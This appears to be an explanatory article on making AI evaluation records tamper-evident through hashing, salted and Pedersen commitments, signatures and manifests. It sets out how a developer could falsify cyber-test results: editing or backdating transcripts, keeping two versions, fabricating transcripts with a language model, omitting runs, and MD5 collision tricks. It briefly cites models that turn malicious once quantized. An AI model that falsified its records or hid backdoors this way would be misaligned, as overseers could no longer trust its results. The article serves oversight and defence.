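# Cryptographic hashing, commitments and trusted timestamping for tamper-evident AI evaluation records

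## What an evaluation record is and how it could be falsified

Companies that build large AI models test them before and after release, partly to find out whether a model could do serious damage, such as breaking into a computer network. These tests are called evaluations. Companies rely on the results when deciding whether to release a model, and regulators or courts may want to examine them years later. An evaluation record is the set of files behind such a result. The record is tamper-evident if anyone who later receives the files can tell whether they have changed since a given date. Cryptography can make a record tamper-evident with little effort. The company publishes a short fingerprint of the files at the time of the test, has an outside party date it, and keeps the files private until someone with a right to see them asks.

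### What a test leaves behind

Suppose the company that built a model (the developer) tests it on 400 cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a practice server. Models behave differently from one attempt to the next, so the developer runs each task five times, for a total of 2,000 attempts. The model succeeds in 620 of them, and the developer publishes a pass rate of 31%. Three years later, a verifier (an auditor, regulator or court) receives a disk containing the evaluation record and asks whether it is the original.

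A full record of that test has these parts:

- the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced and that make up the model
- the harness, the code that presents tasks to the model, gives it tools, collects its answers and scores them
- the settings, including the elicitation: the prompts, tools and tuning used to bring out what the model can do
- the task set, here 400 tasks with the criteria for success
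- the transcripts, 2,000 of them, each the full log of one attempt at one task
- the scores, a pass or a fail for each transcript
- the published claim, "31%", with the rule that produced it

Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute, writes much of this into a single log file. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the log holds the task and model names, the creation time, the generation settings, token counts, any error, and the input, output, target answer and score of every sample. It records the model's name but not its weights, and the name does not reliably identify the weights. In *MemStrata*, a test of a memory system for chatbots, Yadav (2026) identifies the locally run model by a fingerprint because its name tag could later point to something else. Yadav had no such fingerprint for the commercial model that graded the answers, and concedes that requesting a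 model by name does not prove which weights the provider ran.

A developer who can choose the scoring rule after the test could report very different success rates from the same unaltered transcripts. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) describes an AI agent with a 97% success rate if one success in three tries is enough, and about 34% if all three must succeed. Suppose each attempt in the cyber test had an independent 31% chance of success. The model would then solve about 84% of the tasks at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.69⁵), and 0.3% of them all five times (0.31⁵). Real tasks differ in difficulty, which brings those two figures closer together, but they could still be far apart.

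### Who holds the record, and why that matters

The evaluator is whoever designs or runs the test, often a team inside the developer. Even when the evaluator is an outside group, the developer usually keeps the files. The verifier therefore depends on a party with an interest in the result.

That interest can favor a lower or a higher score. Suppose the developer had promised to hold back any model that passed more than 35% of attempts, and the true count was 740, or 37%. Changing 120 passes to fails would lower the count to 620, or 31%, and allow the release. A developer selling the model to security firms would prefer the higher count. After an accident, the developer may want only to delete the transcript in which the model attacked a machine outside the test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of ways to check compliance with AI treaties,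 rates self-reported evaluations as highly feasible but adds that they provide "very little confidence" on their own.

Evaluation records are easy to alter. Inspect lets users correct scores after a run, for example if the automatic grader had a bug, and its score-editing function keeps the old value and records who made the change and why. But users can also load a log with the same library, change it directly and write it back without leaving a note. In a passage about the danger of running code named in a stranger's log, UK AISI warns that "whoever wrote a log controls every field in it". Wattamwar and colleagues, who propose a common format for testing agents, acknowledge the same weakness in their own design, whose reports are unsigned files that "any party in the chain could edit".

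Rerunning the test would probably not help the verifier much. Yadav sent unchanged requests again with the same random seed, and 1.5% to 2.3% of the labels changed. At that rate, 30 to 46 of the 2,000 cyber attempts would come out differently even if nobody cheated. Long agent runs may well vary more, because one early choice alters everything after it. A rerun with 605 passes would make the 31% plausible, but it could not show that any particular transcript is the one from three years ago.

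Computer security has a standard way to model a record-keeper who may be the attacker. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) considers an untrusted logger, whom auditors challenge to prove that individual entries are still present and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. Its threat model assumes that nobody knows when the logger will become dishonest, and it aims to protect the events logged before then. This fits AI testing fairly well, because a developer may be honest at the time of a test and acquire a reason to falsify the record two years later.

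### Five ways to falsify it

The simplest fraud is to edit the record after publication. The developer could swap a pass on one task with a fail on another, or cut three lines from a transcript, and the overall score would still be 31%. Publishing the score does little to prevent such edits, because 620 passes can be distributed among 2,000 attempts in more than 10⁵⁰⁰ ways.

Backdating means passing off a new file as an old one. A developer that skipped a test before release could run it a month later with the computer's clock set back. Inspect records the time in the log and, by default, in the file name, but whoever controls the files can change it in both places.

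A developer could also keep two versions of the record, showing a regulator one with 620 passes and a customer who wants a capable model one with 900. Neither recipient would have reason to be suspicious until they compared their copies.

Hashing, timestamps and witnesses each address one of these three frauds. A published digest exposes later edits. A timestamp from an outside service exposes backdating, because the developer does not control that service's clock. Witnesses are independent parties that check and countersign what the developer publishes, which makes it hard to maintain two versions.

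If the developer had a language model invent 2,000 plausible transcripts, then published their digest and got it dated, every later check would still succeed. The fifth fraud is to leave out runs, for example by testing four times and recording only the most convenient result. Yadav acknowledges that hashes and signatures detect changes but do not stop a reporter from inventing a run or selecting favourable outcomes.

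### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

A tamper-proof record would be one that nobody can alter. Engineers mostly treat that as an aspiration. Crosby and Wallach describe the commercial products of their day as "write only" hardware appliances, whose security depended on the appliance operating correctly. The holder of a tamper-evident record can change or destroy it, but cannot then pass off the result as the original. Tamper evidence is the realistic goal for a developer that keeps its own files on its own machines.

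The idea is older than computers. Robert Hooke discovered his law of springs in 1660 and first published it as *ceiiinosssttuv*, the sorted letters of *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"). He could later unscramble the letters to prove he had known the law when he published them, without revealing it to his rivals in the meantime. Galileo had done the same in 1610 with a string of 37 letters that could be rearranged into a Latin sentence saying he had observed the most distant planet, Saturn, to have a triple form.

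Johannes Kepler tried to solve Galileo's puzzle and rearranged the same 37 letters into a different sentence, a greeting to the twin children of Mars, which he took to mean that Mars had two moons. The anagram hid Galileo's claim but did not commit him to a single one. A less scrupulous astronomer could have waited to see which discovery held up before revealing a solution to match.

### Hash functions

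A cryptographic hash function does what the anagram did and closes that gap. It maps data of any length to a short string of fixed length, the digest. The US standards agency's glossary, in the entry NIST's *Cryptographic hash function*, likens the result to a fingerprint of the file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always returns 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 hexadecimal characters, whether the input is one word or a terabyte of model weights. CodeKit's *Understanding SHA-256 Hash* gives the digests of one word with a small and a capital first letter, and anyone can recompute them:

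```
SHA-256("hello") = 2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824
SHA-256("Hello") = 185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969
```

In standard text encoding, those two inputs differ by a single bit. A similar example on Computer Science Wiki uses SHA-224, a related function with a shorter output. Adding a full stop to a sentence changes 111 of the 224 bits in the digest, about as many as would differ between two unrelated digests.

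To commit to a record R, the developer computes d = H(R), where H is the hash function, and publishes d. Three years later, the verifier receives some files R′, computes H(R′) and compares it with d. If even one character in the 2,000 transcripts has changed, the two values will differ, but a single digest of the whole record does not show where the change is.

NIST defines three properties that make this work, and each blocks a different attack.

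- Preimage resistance: given a randomly chosen digest, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it. Outsiders who see d cannot work backwards to the files.
- Second-preimage resistance: given one input, nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same digest. Once d is public, no one can make a substitute record to match it.
- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same digest.

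Collision resistance is a stronger requirement than second-preimage resistance, and it matters most here because the developer writes the record. Without it, a dishonest developer could draft one version with 620 passes and another with 500 before publishing anything, then vary invisible details such as trailing spaces in both until a draft of one had the same digest as a draft of the other. It could publish that digest and decide years later which version to produce.

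This attack is likely to succeed once the attacker has around 2¹²⁸ drafts, because q drafts form about q²/2 pairs and each pair matches with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. A machine computing 10¹⁸ digests a second would need about ten trillion years to hash that many. Finding a second preimage by trial takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, 2¹²⁸ times as many.

Preimage resistance protects only data that outsiders cannot guess. If the developer hashed only the number of passes, there would be 2,001 possible inputs, and a rival could try them all in well under a second. The usual remedy is to hash the data together with a salt, which is a secret random number.

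### Digital signatures

A digest does not show who computed it, so the developer adds a digital signature. The developer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to sign the digest d, producing a signature s = Sign(private key, d). Anyone can then run Verify(public key, d, s) to check that the signature belongs to exactly that digest and came from the holder of the private key. According to one definition in NIST's *digital signature* entry, signatures protect authenticity and integrity and provide non-repudiation, but they do not provide confidentiality. Non-repudiation means that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed.

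Signatures protect well against outsiders. A hacker who changes a transcript on the developer's server cannot produce a valid signature for the altered version without the key. Signatures protect much less against the developer, which can sign a doctored record as easily as a genuine one and put any date in it. They do make it riskier for the developer to keep two versions. If the regulator and the customer compare their records and find different signed digests for the same test, the two digests together form a proof that the developer will struggle to explain away without claiming that someone stole its key.

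A valid signature on the disk shows who vouches for the 2,000 transcripts, but to check whether they are the originals, the verifier needs a digest that the developer published or gave to someone else three years ago.

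## Commitments that fix a file without showing it

A developer will publish digests in advance only if competitors learn nothing from them, but anyone can recover a short or predictable file from its bare digest by hashing guesses until one matches. Cryptographers prevent this with a commitment, a published value that fixes some data without revealing it. The publisher can later open the commitment, but only to that data. Halevi and Micali, in *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing*, compare this to handing over a message in a locked box and supplying the key later. A company bidding for a contract could commit to its price so that those who receive the bid cannot leak the price to a rival.

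### Committing and opening

Suppose the developer has finished the cyber test with 620 passes but wants to keep the result private until it releases the model in two months. The message m is the text "620".

1. The developer draws a random salt r of 256 bits.
2. It computes C = H(r, m), publishes C, and keeps r and m secret.
3. To open the commitment, it gives r and m to the verifier.
4. The verifier computes H(r, m) and accepts the result if it equals C.

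The salt r raises the maximum number of guesses a rival would need from 2,001 to 2,001 × 2²⁵⁶. According to Cook (2026) in *Exahash, Zettahash, Yottahash*, the world's Bitcoin miners together compute 1.136 × 10²¹ hashes per second. At that rate, trying every combination would take about 6 × 10⁵¹ years, compared with about half a minute if the salt were only 64 bits long.

The developer has to draw a new salt for every commitment. Suppose it committed separately to the result of each of the 400 tasks, used the same salt throughout, and later opened one commitment. Everyone would then know the salt, r, and could work out the other 399 results by trying the six possible values for each, from zero passes to five.

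Model weights need less protection. A model with 100 billion 16-bit weights fills 1.6 trillion bits, so nobody can list all the candidate files, and even an unsalted digest gives an outsider no practical way to reconstruct the weights. But the digest does let anyone test a copy they already hold. If a thief offers stolen weights for sale, the buyer can hash them and check the result against the published digest to confirm that they are genuine. Unsalted digests also show when two files are identical. If the developer published the same digest in March and in September, everyone could see that it had tested the same model twice. A salt prevents both leaks, because the holder of a copy cannot compute C without r.

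### Binding and hiding

Cryptographers require a commitment scheme to be binding and hiding, and they define each property as a game that an attacker should lose. Seurin sets out both games in *Commitment Schemes*. In the binding game, the attacker is the developer, who wins by producing one value C and two openings, (r, m) and (r′, m′), that contain different messages and that a verifier would accept. In the hiding game, the attacker is an outsider, who names two messages, say "620" and "740". The developer tosses a coin to choose which one to commit to, and the outsider wins by guessing the choice noticeably more often than half the time.

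Binding follows from collision resistance, because two valid openings of the same C would be two different inputs with the same digest. If a developer used a predictable salt, others could guess its message, but the developer would still be bound to it.

Hiding needs a stronger assumption than collision resistance because, as Seurin points out, a collision-resistant function could still reveal the first bit of the message. For example, a function could output the SHA-256 digest of m followed by the first bit of m. Any collision in this function would also be a collision in SHA-256, so the commitment would be just as binding. But if the first bit records whether the model passed, the commitment reveals the result.

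The usual argument for hiding treats the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary table that assigns every input its own random output. An outsider who has not looked up the right salt in this table sees only 256 random bits. According to lecture notes from Stanford, the model is controversial but pervasive in practice. SHA-256 is a short public program rather than a random table, so the argument gives good reason for confidence in hiding but does not prove it.

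Even a perfectly random function would leak a little information to an opponent with unlimited computing power. Halevi and Micali note that such an opponent could count how many salts produce the published digest when hashed with each candidate message. With a 256-bit salt and a 256-bit digest, about 37% of the wrong pass counts would have no such salt, so the opponent could rule them out.

Halevi and Micali designed a scheme that provably hides the file, even from that opponent, assuming only that the hash function is collision resistant. The developer first hashes its file m to a digest s = H(m). It then draws a random string x several times as long as a digest and picks a random scrambling function h for which h(x) = s. For example, h can multiply x by a random binary matrix and add a random offset. The developer publishes H(x) and the description of h, and later opens the commitment by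 revealing x and m. H(x) is much shorter than x, so a vast number of candidates for x remain, and h spreads them almost evenly over all possible digests. The commitment is about nine digests long, or some 290 bytes, compared with 32 for a salted hash. The difference is trivial next to a terabyte of weights, but the salted hash is simpler and more common.

### Pedersen commitments

Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, took a different route and obtained perfect hiding. The scheme uses two public numbers, g and h, and a large prime p. To commit to a number m, the developer draws a random r and publishes

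C = gᵐ × hʳ mod p

where "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. To open the commitment, it reveals m and r.

In a toy version with p = 23, g = 2 and h = 3, the powers of g and h repeat every 11 steps. Committing to m = 4 with r = 6 gives 2⁴ × 3⁶ mod 23 = 3. Committing to m = 7 with r = 7 also gives 3, and each of the other nine possible values of m gives 3 for exactly one r. Since the developer picked r at random, the 3 reveals nothing about m, even to someone with unlimited computing power.

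A second opening therefore always exists, and the developer is bound only because it cannot find one. Finding one requires the discrete logarithm of h, the exponent a for which gᵃ mod p = h. In the toy version anyone can find a by trial (2⁸ mod 23 = 3), but cryptographers believe that this search is infeasible on ordinary computers when p has many hundreds of digits. However, a developer that chose h itself could choose the exponent a, compute h from it, and then open any commitment as any number it liked. Seurin recommends deriving g and h by hashing innocuous public text, so that nobody knows a, and points to an e-voting system from Scytl and Swiss Post in which someone could have exploited this trapdoor.

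No scheme can be both unconditionally hiding and unconditionally binding. With unlimited computing power, a developer can find a second opening if C could have come from any message, and an outsider can find the message if only one fits C. Pedersen's scheme suits secrets that must stay hidden however much computing advances. But an evaluation record is mainly meant to hold the developer to its word, so a salted hash is probably the better choice. Pedersen commitments also apply to numbers of limited size, so the developer would have to hash a file before committing to it, and binding would then depend on both the security of the hash function and the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms.

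Multiplying Pedersen commitments to 400 task scores gives a commitment to their total, which the developer could open without opening any single score. Many zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement about data without revealing it, build on this property.

### The birthday bound

Binding depends on how hard it is to find a collision, and collisions are much easier to find than most people expect. In a class of 30 children, the chance that at least one was born on 16 September is about 8%, but the chance that at least two share a birthday is about 70%, because the children form 435 pairs and any pair could match.

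Digests follow the same arithmetic. If an attacker hashes q different files with an n-bit hash function, the chance of at least one collision is roughly

p ≈ 1 − e^(−q²/2N), where N = 2ⁿ

and it reaches one half when q is about 1.18 × 2^(n/2). Doubling the length of the digest therefore squares the work, near enough. The table gives the number of hashes for an even chance of a collision, the average number for a second preimage, and the time that each would take at the speed of the Bitcoin network.

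| Digest length | Collision | Second preimage |
|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ hashes, 0.02 seconds | 3.4 × 10³⁸ hashes, 9.5 billion years |
| 256 bits | 4.0 × 10³⁸ hashes, 11 billion years | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ hashes, 3 × 10⁴⁸ years |

The second-preimage column applies to an outsider who wants to replace a record after its digest is public, and the collision column to a developer that drafts both versions beforehand. The developer needs a draft of one version to match a draft of the other, rather than a match between any two drafts, which raises the total number of hashes by about 40%. A 130-line log provides enough drafts, because adding or omitting a space at the end of each line gives 2¹³⁰ variants.

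This is why a 128-bit digest is too short for an evaluation record, however good the hash function. It would stop a hacker for billions of years but not a well-funded developer. For SHA-256, NIST's *Hash Functions* lists a second-preimage strength of 256 bits, less an amount that grows with the length of the file. For 200 gigabytes of weights, that amount is about 32 bits, so a second-preimage attack is still infeasible.

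### Twelve election winners with one digest

These figures assume that nobody has a faster method than trial and error. Researchers found a faster method for MD5, a once very common hash function with 128-bit digests. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues presented the first MD5 collision in 2004, but the colliding messages looked like random characters, and many practitioners thought the attack had little practical use.

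In November 2007, a year before the US presidential election, three cryptographers announced that they had predicted the winner with a Sony PlayStation 3. Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007), in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, explained that they would keep the prediction secret so as not to influence voters. As a commitment they published the MD5 digest of a PDF file:

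```
3D515DEAD7AA16560ABA3E9DF05CBC80
```

On the same web page, they revealed that they had made twelve PDF files, each naming a different winner and all with that digest. Ten could be downloaded, including those naming Barack Obama, John McCain, Paris Hilton and Oprah Winfrey. After the election, they could have produced the file naming the actual winner and thrown away the rest.

Even a bit-by-bit inspection of each file would have found only one candidate's name. This improved on a 2005 demonstration by Magnus Daum and Stefan Lucks, whose two colliding documents each contained both texts but displayed only one, so a close look at either file exposed the fraud. Stevens and colleagues also published a digital signature on the shared digest, which was valid for all twelve files. A timestamp on the digest from an outside service would likewise have applied to all twelve.

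The method relies on a chosen-prefix collision. The attacker starts with any two beginnings, P and P′, and computes two short additions, S and S′, such that P followed by S has the same digest as P′ followed by S′. *Chosen-prefix collisions for MD5 and applications* (Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger, 2012) describes how to compute S and S′. In Wang's attack, by contrast, the two files had to be identical up to the point where the colliding data began.

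MD5 reads a file in blocks of 512 bits and carries a 128-bit internal state from each block to the next. Reading P and reading P′ produce two unrelated states. The attacker first runs a birthday search for a few extra bits that make the states differ only in a pattern the attacker knows how to remove. Several specially built blocks then cancel the remaining differences one after another until the states are equal. After that, the attacker can add any identical ending to both files, and the digests will still match. In the election files, the extra bits and blocks were inside an image that no common PDF reader displays.

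To join twelve files, the three researchers made pairs of files collide, then made the shared state of one pair collide with the shared state of another, and so on. Each collision merges two groups into one, so twelve files took eleven collisions. The researchers had started with eight files and added four, including Al Gore's, after the announcement that he would share the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize.

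Each collision took less than two days on one PlayStation 3 and one ordinary PC. By 2009 the researchers needed about 2³⁹ steps, or a day on the PC alone, whereas trial and error would need about 2⁶⁴ steps. Later work cut the time to under five minutes.

A developer could prepare twelve test reports with the same MD5 digest but different pass rates, from 15% to 70%. It could publish the digest before releasing the model and decide after an accident which report to show. A salt would not prevent this, because the developer chooses it and can put it at the start of every report before computing the collisions.

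An outsider could not use the same method, because the attacker must be able to shape the files before anyone hashes them. Stevens and colleagues stress that their attack is not a second-preimage attack and cannot target an existing file whose digest is already public. People who use MD5 to check that a download arrived intact may therefore have had no trouble with it, but that does not show MD5 is safe for evaluation records, because the developer writes those itself.

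### Lost salts and ambiguous files

A developer can also make a sound commitment useless by losing the salt r. It can still hand over the file, but nobody can check the file against C, and no search will recover the missing 256 bits. The verifier cannot distinguish an accidental loss from a refusal, so a developer that regrets its result can claim to have lost the salt. Lodging a copy with an auditor or a law firm makes that excuse harder to use. However, the holder of the salt could work out a short message, such as a pass count, by trying possible values, so the developer has to trust the holder not to do this. A developer could also publish several commitments and open only the most convenient one, which is a form of leaving out runs.

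A digest cannot restore a lost file, and a slightly damaged file is almost as bad. If even one of the 1.6 trillion bits in the weights flips, the digest no longer matches, and the verifier cannot tell a failing disk from a forgery. The developer should keep several copies and rehash them periodically, so that it can replace a damaged copy while a good one still exists.

A less obvious failure lies in the comma in H(r, m). A hash function takes a single string of bytes, so software has to join the salt and the message somehow. Suppose it writes one after the other and does not fix the length of the salt. A developer could then open the same commitment in two ways:

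```
salt ...a9c    message 620    joined: ...a9c620
salt ...a9c6   message 20     joined: ...a9c620
```

The joined strings are identical, so their digests are too, and the developer can claim either 620 passes or 20. This breaks binding even if the hash function has no weakness. Fixing the length of the salt prevents it, as does writing the length of each field before the field itself. NIST has also standardized TupleHash, which hashes a list of strings so that the boundaries between them affect the digest.

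Honest developers can run into the reverse problem, where the same data produces different bytes. If two programs save the same settings in a different order, or print the same number with a different number of decimal places, the digests will not match. In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they committed to the parameters of a small text classifier with SHA-256 and a random salt, so they fixed the order of the fields and rounded every parameter to eight decimal places before hashing. Rounding slightly weakens the binding, because two models that agree to eight places can share a commitment. A developer can avoid both problems by hashing its stored weight files directly and keeping those exact files, without converting them to a newer format.

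## Which files to hash, and what a matching hash shows

The weights are only one of about a dozen things that produced the 31% pass rate. If the developer hashes only the weights, it can still change the prompts or scoring rules afterwards and get a different number. A verifier needs a digest of everything that could have affected the result.

### From the weights to the analysis code

Without a digest of the weights, the verifier cannot tell which version of the model took the test. Developers save many versions during training, and further training after the test can make a model better or worse at hacking. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could change it between the end of training and publication. The developer also has to hash any adapters, small add-on files that change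 a model's behavior without changing its main weights. If the developer tested the model with an adapter that made it refuse to write attack code, and left the adapter out of the record, the weights would still match, but the verifier would not know why the score was so low.

The tokenizer splits text into short pieces and gives each piece a number, and the model receives only those numbers. The tokenizer is a small file, usually stored beside the weights with a template that marks where each speaker's turn begins. A capable model can produce nonsense when run with the wrong tokenizer or template, and a verifier without the originals could not distinguish this from a weak model's output.

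Inference software, which runs the model, can round the weights as it loads them, for example from 16 bits each to 4, to save memory. The files on disk would still match their digests, even though the test used the rounded weights. The developer should therefore record the software version, the numerical precision and the type of chip. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that current checks cover the model but not the libraries and drivers it depends on.

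The harness sets how many steps the model gets and when an attempt ends. If its code is missing, the verifier cannot tell whether the model failed a task or ran out of time just before solving it.

A container image is a packaged copy of an operating system and its installed programs. The cyber test would need images for the model's workspace and for the practice servers it attacks. If the server images are gone, nobody can check that the servers had the flaws the model was supposed to find. A routine security update before the test could have fixed some of those flaws and made the tasks impossible.

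The system prompt gives the model its instructions before the task. One extra sentence telling it to ask permission before attacking anything could turn hundreds of passes into fails. Tool settings, such as whether the model can reach the internet and how long a command may run, can affect the score just as much. The sampling settings control how randomly the model chooses each word and how long an answer can be, and the seed is the number that starts the random number generator. If a verifier reran the test without these details and got a different score, the cause could be the developer's dishonesty or the verifier's own settings.

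A digest of the task set stops the developer from dropping hard tasks after seeing the results. The scoring rules need the same protection, because a verifier who has the transcript but not the rules cannot tell whether the recorded score is right. For example, if a task is to steal a secret file, the verifier needs to know whether stealing half of it counts.

Other people may have copies of the software and the tasks, but nobody can recreate a lost transcript. The transcripts are also the only direct evidence of what the model did, and without them the verifier has only pass/fail results.

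The analysis code turns those 2,000 scores into the published claim. Suppose the practice server crashed in 250 of the attempts scored as failures. Including them gives 620 out of 2,000, or 31%. Leaving them out gives 620 out of 1,750, or 35.4%, which is above the 35% threshold at which the developer had promised to hold back the model. Both choices are defensible, so the verifier needs the code to see which one the developer made.

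### Building a manifest

A manifest, which lists each of these files with its digest, shows which one has changed, whereas a single digest of them all would not.

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a ready-made format from the Open Source Security Foundation, which released version 1.0 of the signing software in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the format that June. It is mainly meant to let people who download a model check that nobody has tampered with it. NVIDIA has used it since March 2025 to sign all of its own models in its online catalog. Google hopes to extend signing to evaluation results. The format works with any kind of file, so a developer could already use it to sign a whole evaluation record.

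The steps are simple:

1. The software computes a digest of every file in a folder. It can also cut large files into shards and hash each shard, so that many processors can work at once.
2. It lists each file's path with its digest, in a fixed order.
3. It can hash this list to get a root, a single value that stands for the whole collection.
4. It signs the list once and saves the list and signature in a small separate file.

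For the cyber test, part of the list might look like this (with invented digests, cut short):

```
model/weights-01-of-10            7be1...
model/tokenizer.json              c92a...
prompts/system.txt                15d0...
transcripts/task-001-try-1.json   e83f...
transcripts/task-001-try-2.json   0a6c...
```

To check a record, the verifier's software first checks the signature, then hashes the files on disk again and compares the new hashes with the signed list, according to the documentation of Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the open-source package that implements OMS.

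The single signature matters because users can mix and match files that are signed separately, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains. A developer could present the weights from March with a system prompt from September, and both signatures would be valid. The paths matter because, if the list contained only digests, the developer could swap the names of two transcripts and move a pass from an easy task to a hard one.

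OMS checks are strict about missing and extra files. When Red Hat deleted one small configuration file from a signed model, the check failed for the whole model. IBM, which signs some of its Granite models, tells users to download all the large weight files before checking and to make sure they have not added, removed or changed anything. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, by OMS contributor ralphbean, describes a similar problem with signed statements about a model, such as security scans. Developers sometimes keep these statements in one file that grows over time, and if the manifest covers that file, adding a legitimate statement breaks the check. Evaluation records would have the same problem with a list of later corrections, so the developer should keep that list outside the manifest and sign it separately.

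A manifest also reveals file names and unsalted digests, so a developer with secrets to protect can keep the manifest private and publish only a salted digest of it.

### How long it takes to hash a terabyte

Sigstore timed an early version of its signing software on a 14-gigabyte model. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) timed the hashing of an 8.6-gigabyte model. The last column of the table scales both results up in proportion.

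| Setup | Measured time | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Sigstore, 48 virtual processors, 1 GB shards in parallel | 14 GB in 2.1 s | 2.5 minutes |
| Sigstore, same machine, no shards | 14 GB in 12.2 s | 15 minutes |
| Gan and Ghodsi, workstation, slowest hash function | 8.6 GB in 26 s | 50 minutes |
| Sigstore, 2 virtual processors | 14 GB in 124 s | 2.5 hours |

These are rough figures, and Sigstore's come from a single run. The fastest speed would require storage that delivers almost 7 gigabytes a second, about the limit of a fast solid-state drive. But even 15 minutes is short compared with the time it takes to run 2,000 attempts at hacking a server, so the developer has time to hash the weights again before every test.

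Graphics chips (GPUs), which run most large models, can hash faster than ordinary processors because they process thousands of blocks at once. Gan and Ghodsi's quickest method was between 11 and 269 times as fast, depending on the model and the hash function. It hashes the weights in the GPU's own memory, so the digest covers the copy that will run. But it cuts the weights into 8-kilobyte blocks and combines the blocks' digests, which gives a different result from hashing the file whole. Sharding the weights also changes the digest. The developer has to record which method it used, because unchanged weights will fail the check if they are hashed a different way.

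### Why harmless copies can have different digests

Most programs would treat these two lines as the same settings, but the order, spacing and number format differ, so the digests do too:

```
{"temperature": 1.0, "max_tokens": 4096}
{"max_tokens":4096,"temperature":1}
```

Many other differences can change a digest without changing the wording of a transcript. Windows and Linux mark the end of a line differently. A computer can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. Zip archives include each file's modification time, so two archives of the same transcripts may not match. An auditor who opens a log in a text editor and saves it can change the digest without typing anything.

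A canonical encoding is a set of rules that gives any piece of data exactly one byte sequence. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, published in 2020 as RFC 8785, sorts the field names, removes optional spaces and specifies how to write each number. It turns both lines above into the second one.

The encoding must also represent different data differently. Kao (2026) makes this a requirement in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, which designs compact log entries for uses such as clinical trials. RFC 8785 can fail to do this for very large numbers because it treats every number as a 64-bit floating-point value, which cannot represent every whole number above 2⁵³. The seeds 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 would both be encoded as the first, so the developer could later claim to have used either. Storing seeds as text solves the problem.

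Transcripts, like weights, need no canonical encoding if the developer keeps the original files. A canonical encoding is more useful for the manifest, which the verifier's software has to rebuild from scratch, and for results in a database, which have no original file.

### Graders and websites outside the developer's control

Suppose the developer uses another company's model, which it can reach only over the internet, to judge whether each transcript passes. The developer can hash the grading prompt, the model's name and every reply, but not the model's weights, which are on the other company's servers. If that company updates or withdraws the model, no verifier can repeat the grading.

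*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft standard, proposes that providers sign each reply together with digests of the request and of the weights that produced it. No production system did this when Sharif published the draft in March 2026, and the draft expired in October. Even if providers adopted this, the signature would prove only what the provider had claimed about its weights. Until they do, the developer could also grade the same transcripts with an open model, whose weights it can hash, and record how often the two graders agree.

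Live websites pose a similar problem. If a task involves looking up a software flaw online, the page may have changed or vanished by the time a verifier repeats the test. The harness can save and hash every page the model receives, although a dishonest developer could have fabricated those pages. Running the test on stored copies makes it repeatable but less realistic, because the model can visit only the pages that someone saved in advance.

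If people grade the transcripts, the developer can hash their instructions, the material they saw and the scores they gave. The developer cannot preserve their judgment, and the same person might score a transcript differently three years later. If two people grade each transcript, and the developer hashes both sets of scores before the graders discuss them, the verifier can at least see how much the result depends on who did the grading.

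### Identical bits and similar behavior

A matching digest shows that a file has the same bits as the one the developer hashed. It does not show that the model is good or that it will behave as it did in the test, since different prompts or software can change its behavior. The Coalition for Secure AI similarly notes that signing a model does not by itself guarantee its performance, fairness or robustness.

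A mismatch does not necessarily mean that the weights changed. Suppose the developer stored the weights in ten files for the test and in forty files for release. Every weight is the same, but none of the file digests match. Converting the weights to another file format can have the same effect.

Hashing each layer of the model separately would solve much of this problem, because a layer contains the same numbers however the model is split into files. Gan and Ghodsi's software can do this. For an image model with 932 layers, the digests and signature took up less than 300 kilobytes. If the developer retrains a few layers, the digests of the others will still match. The October 2025 version of Sigstore's package could hash only files and shards.

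Quantization is harder to deal with because it changes the weights themselves, storing each one in fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run. A quantized model usually acts much like the original, but comparing digests can't show that. This matters if the developer tests the 16-bit version and sells a 4-bit one.

Sharif's draft includes a signed record that links the digests of the original and quantized versions and gives each layer's largest rounding error and mean squared error. Large errors in one layer could be a sign of tampering, but small errors do not guarantee similar behavior. Sharif cites research on models that appear harmless at full precision and become malicious after quantization, an attack with a success rate of 88.7%. A developer that sells a quantized model should probably run at least part of the test on that version.

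### Why a rerun gives different transcripts

Yadav found that identical requests can produce different results even with the same seed. In an example from Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. Setting the model to always choose the most likely next word does not prevent this.

The differences come from rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits gets 100 when it adds 0.4 to 100, and it still has 100 after adding another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A large language model does billions of additions for every word. The discrepancies are usually too small to matter, but when two possible next words are almost tied, a discrepancy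 can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different.

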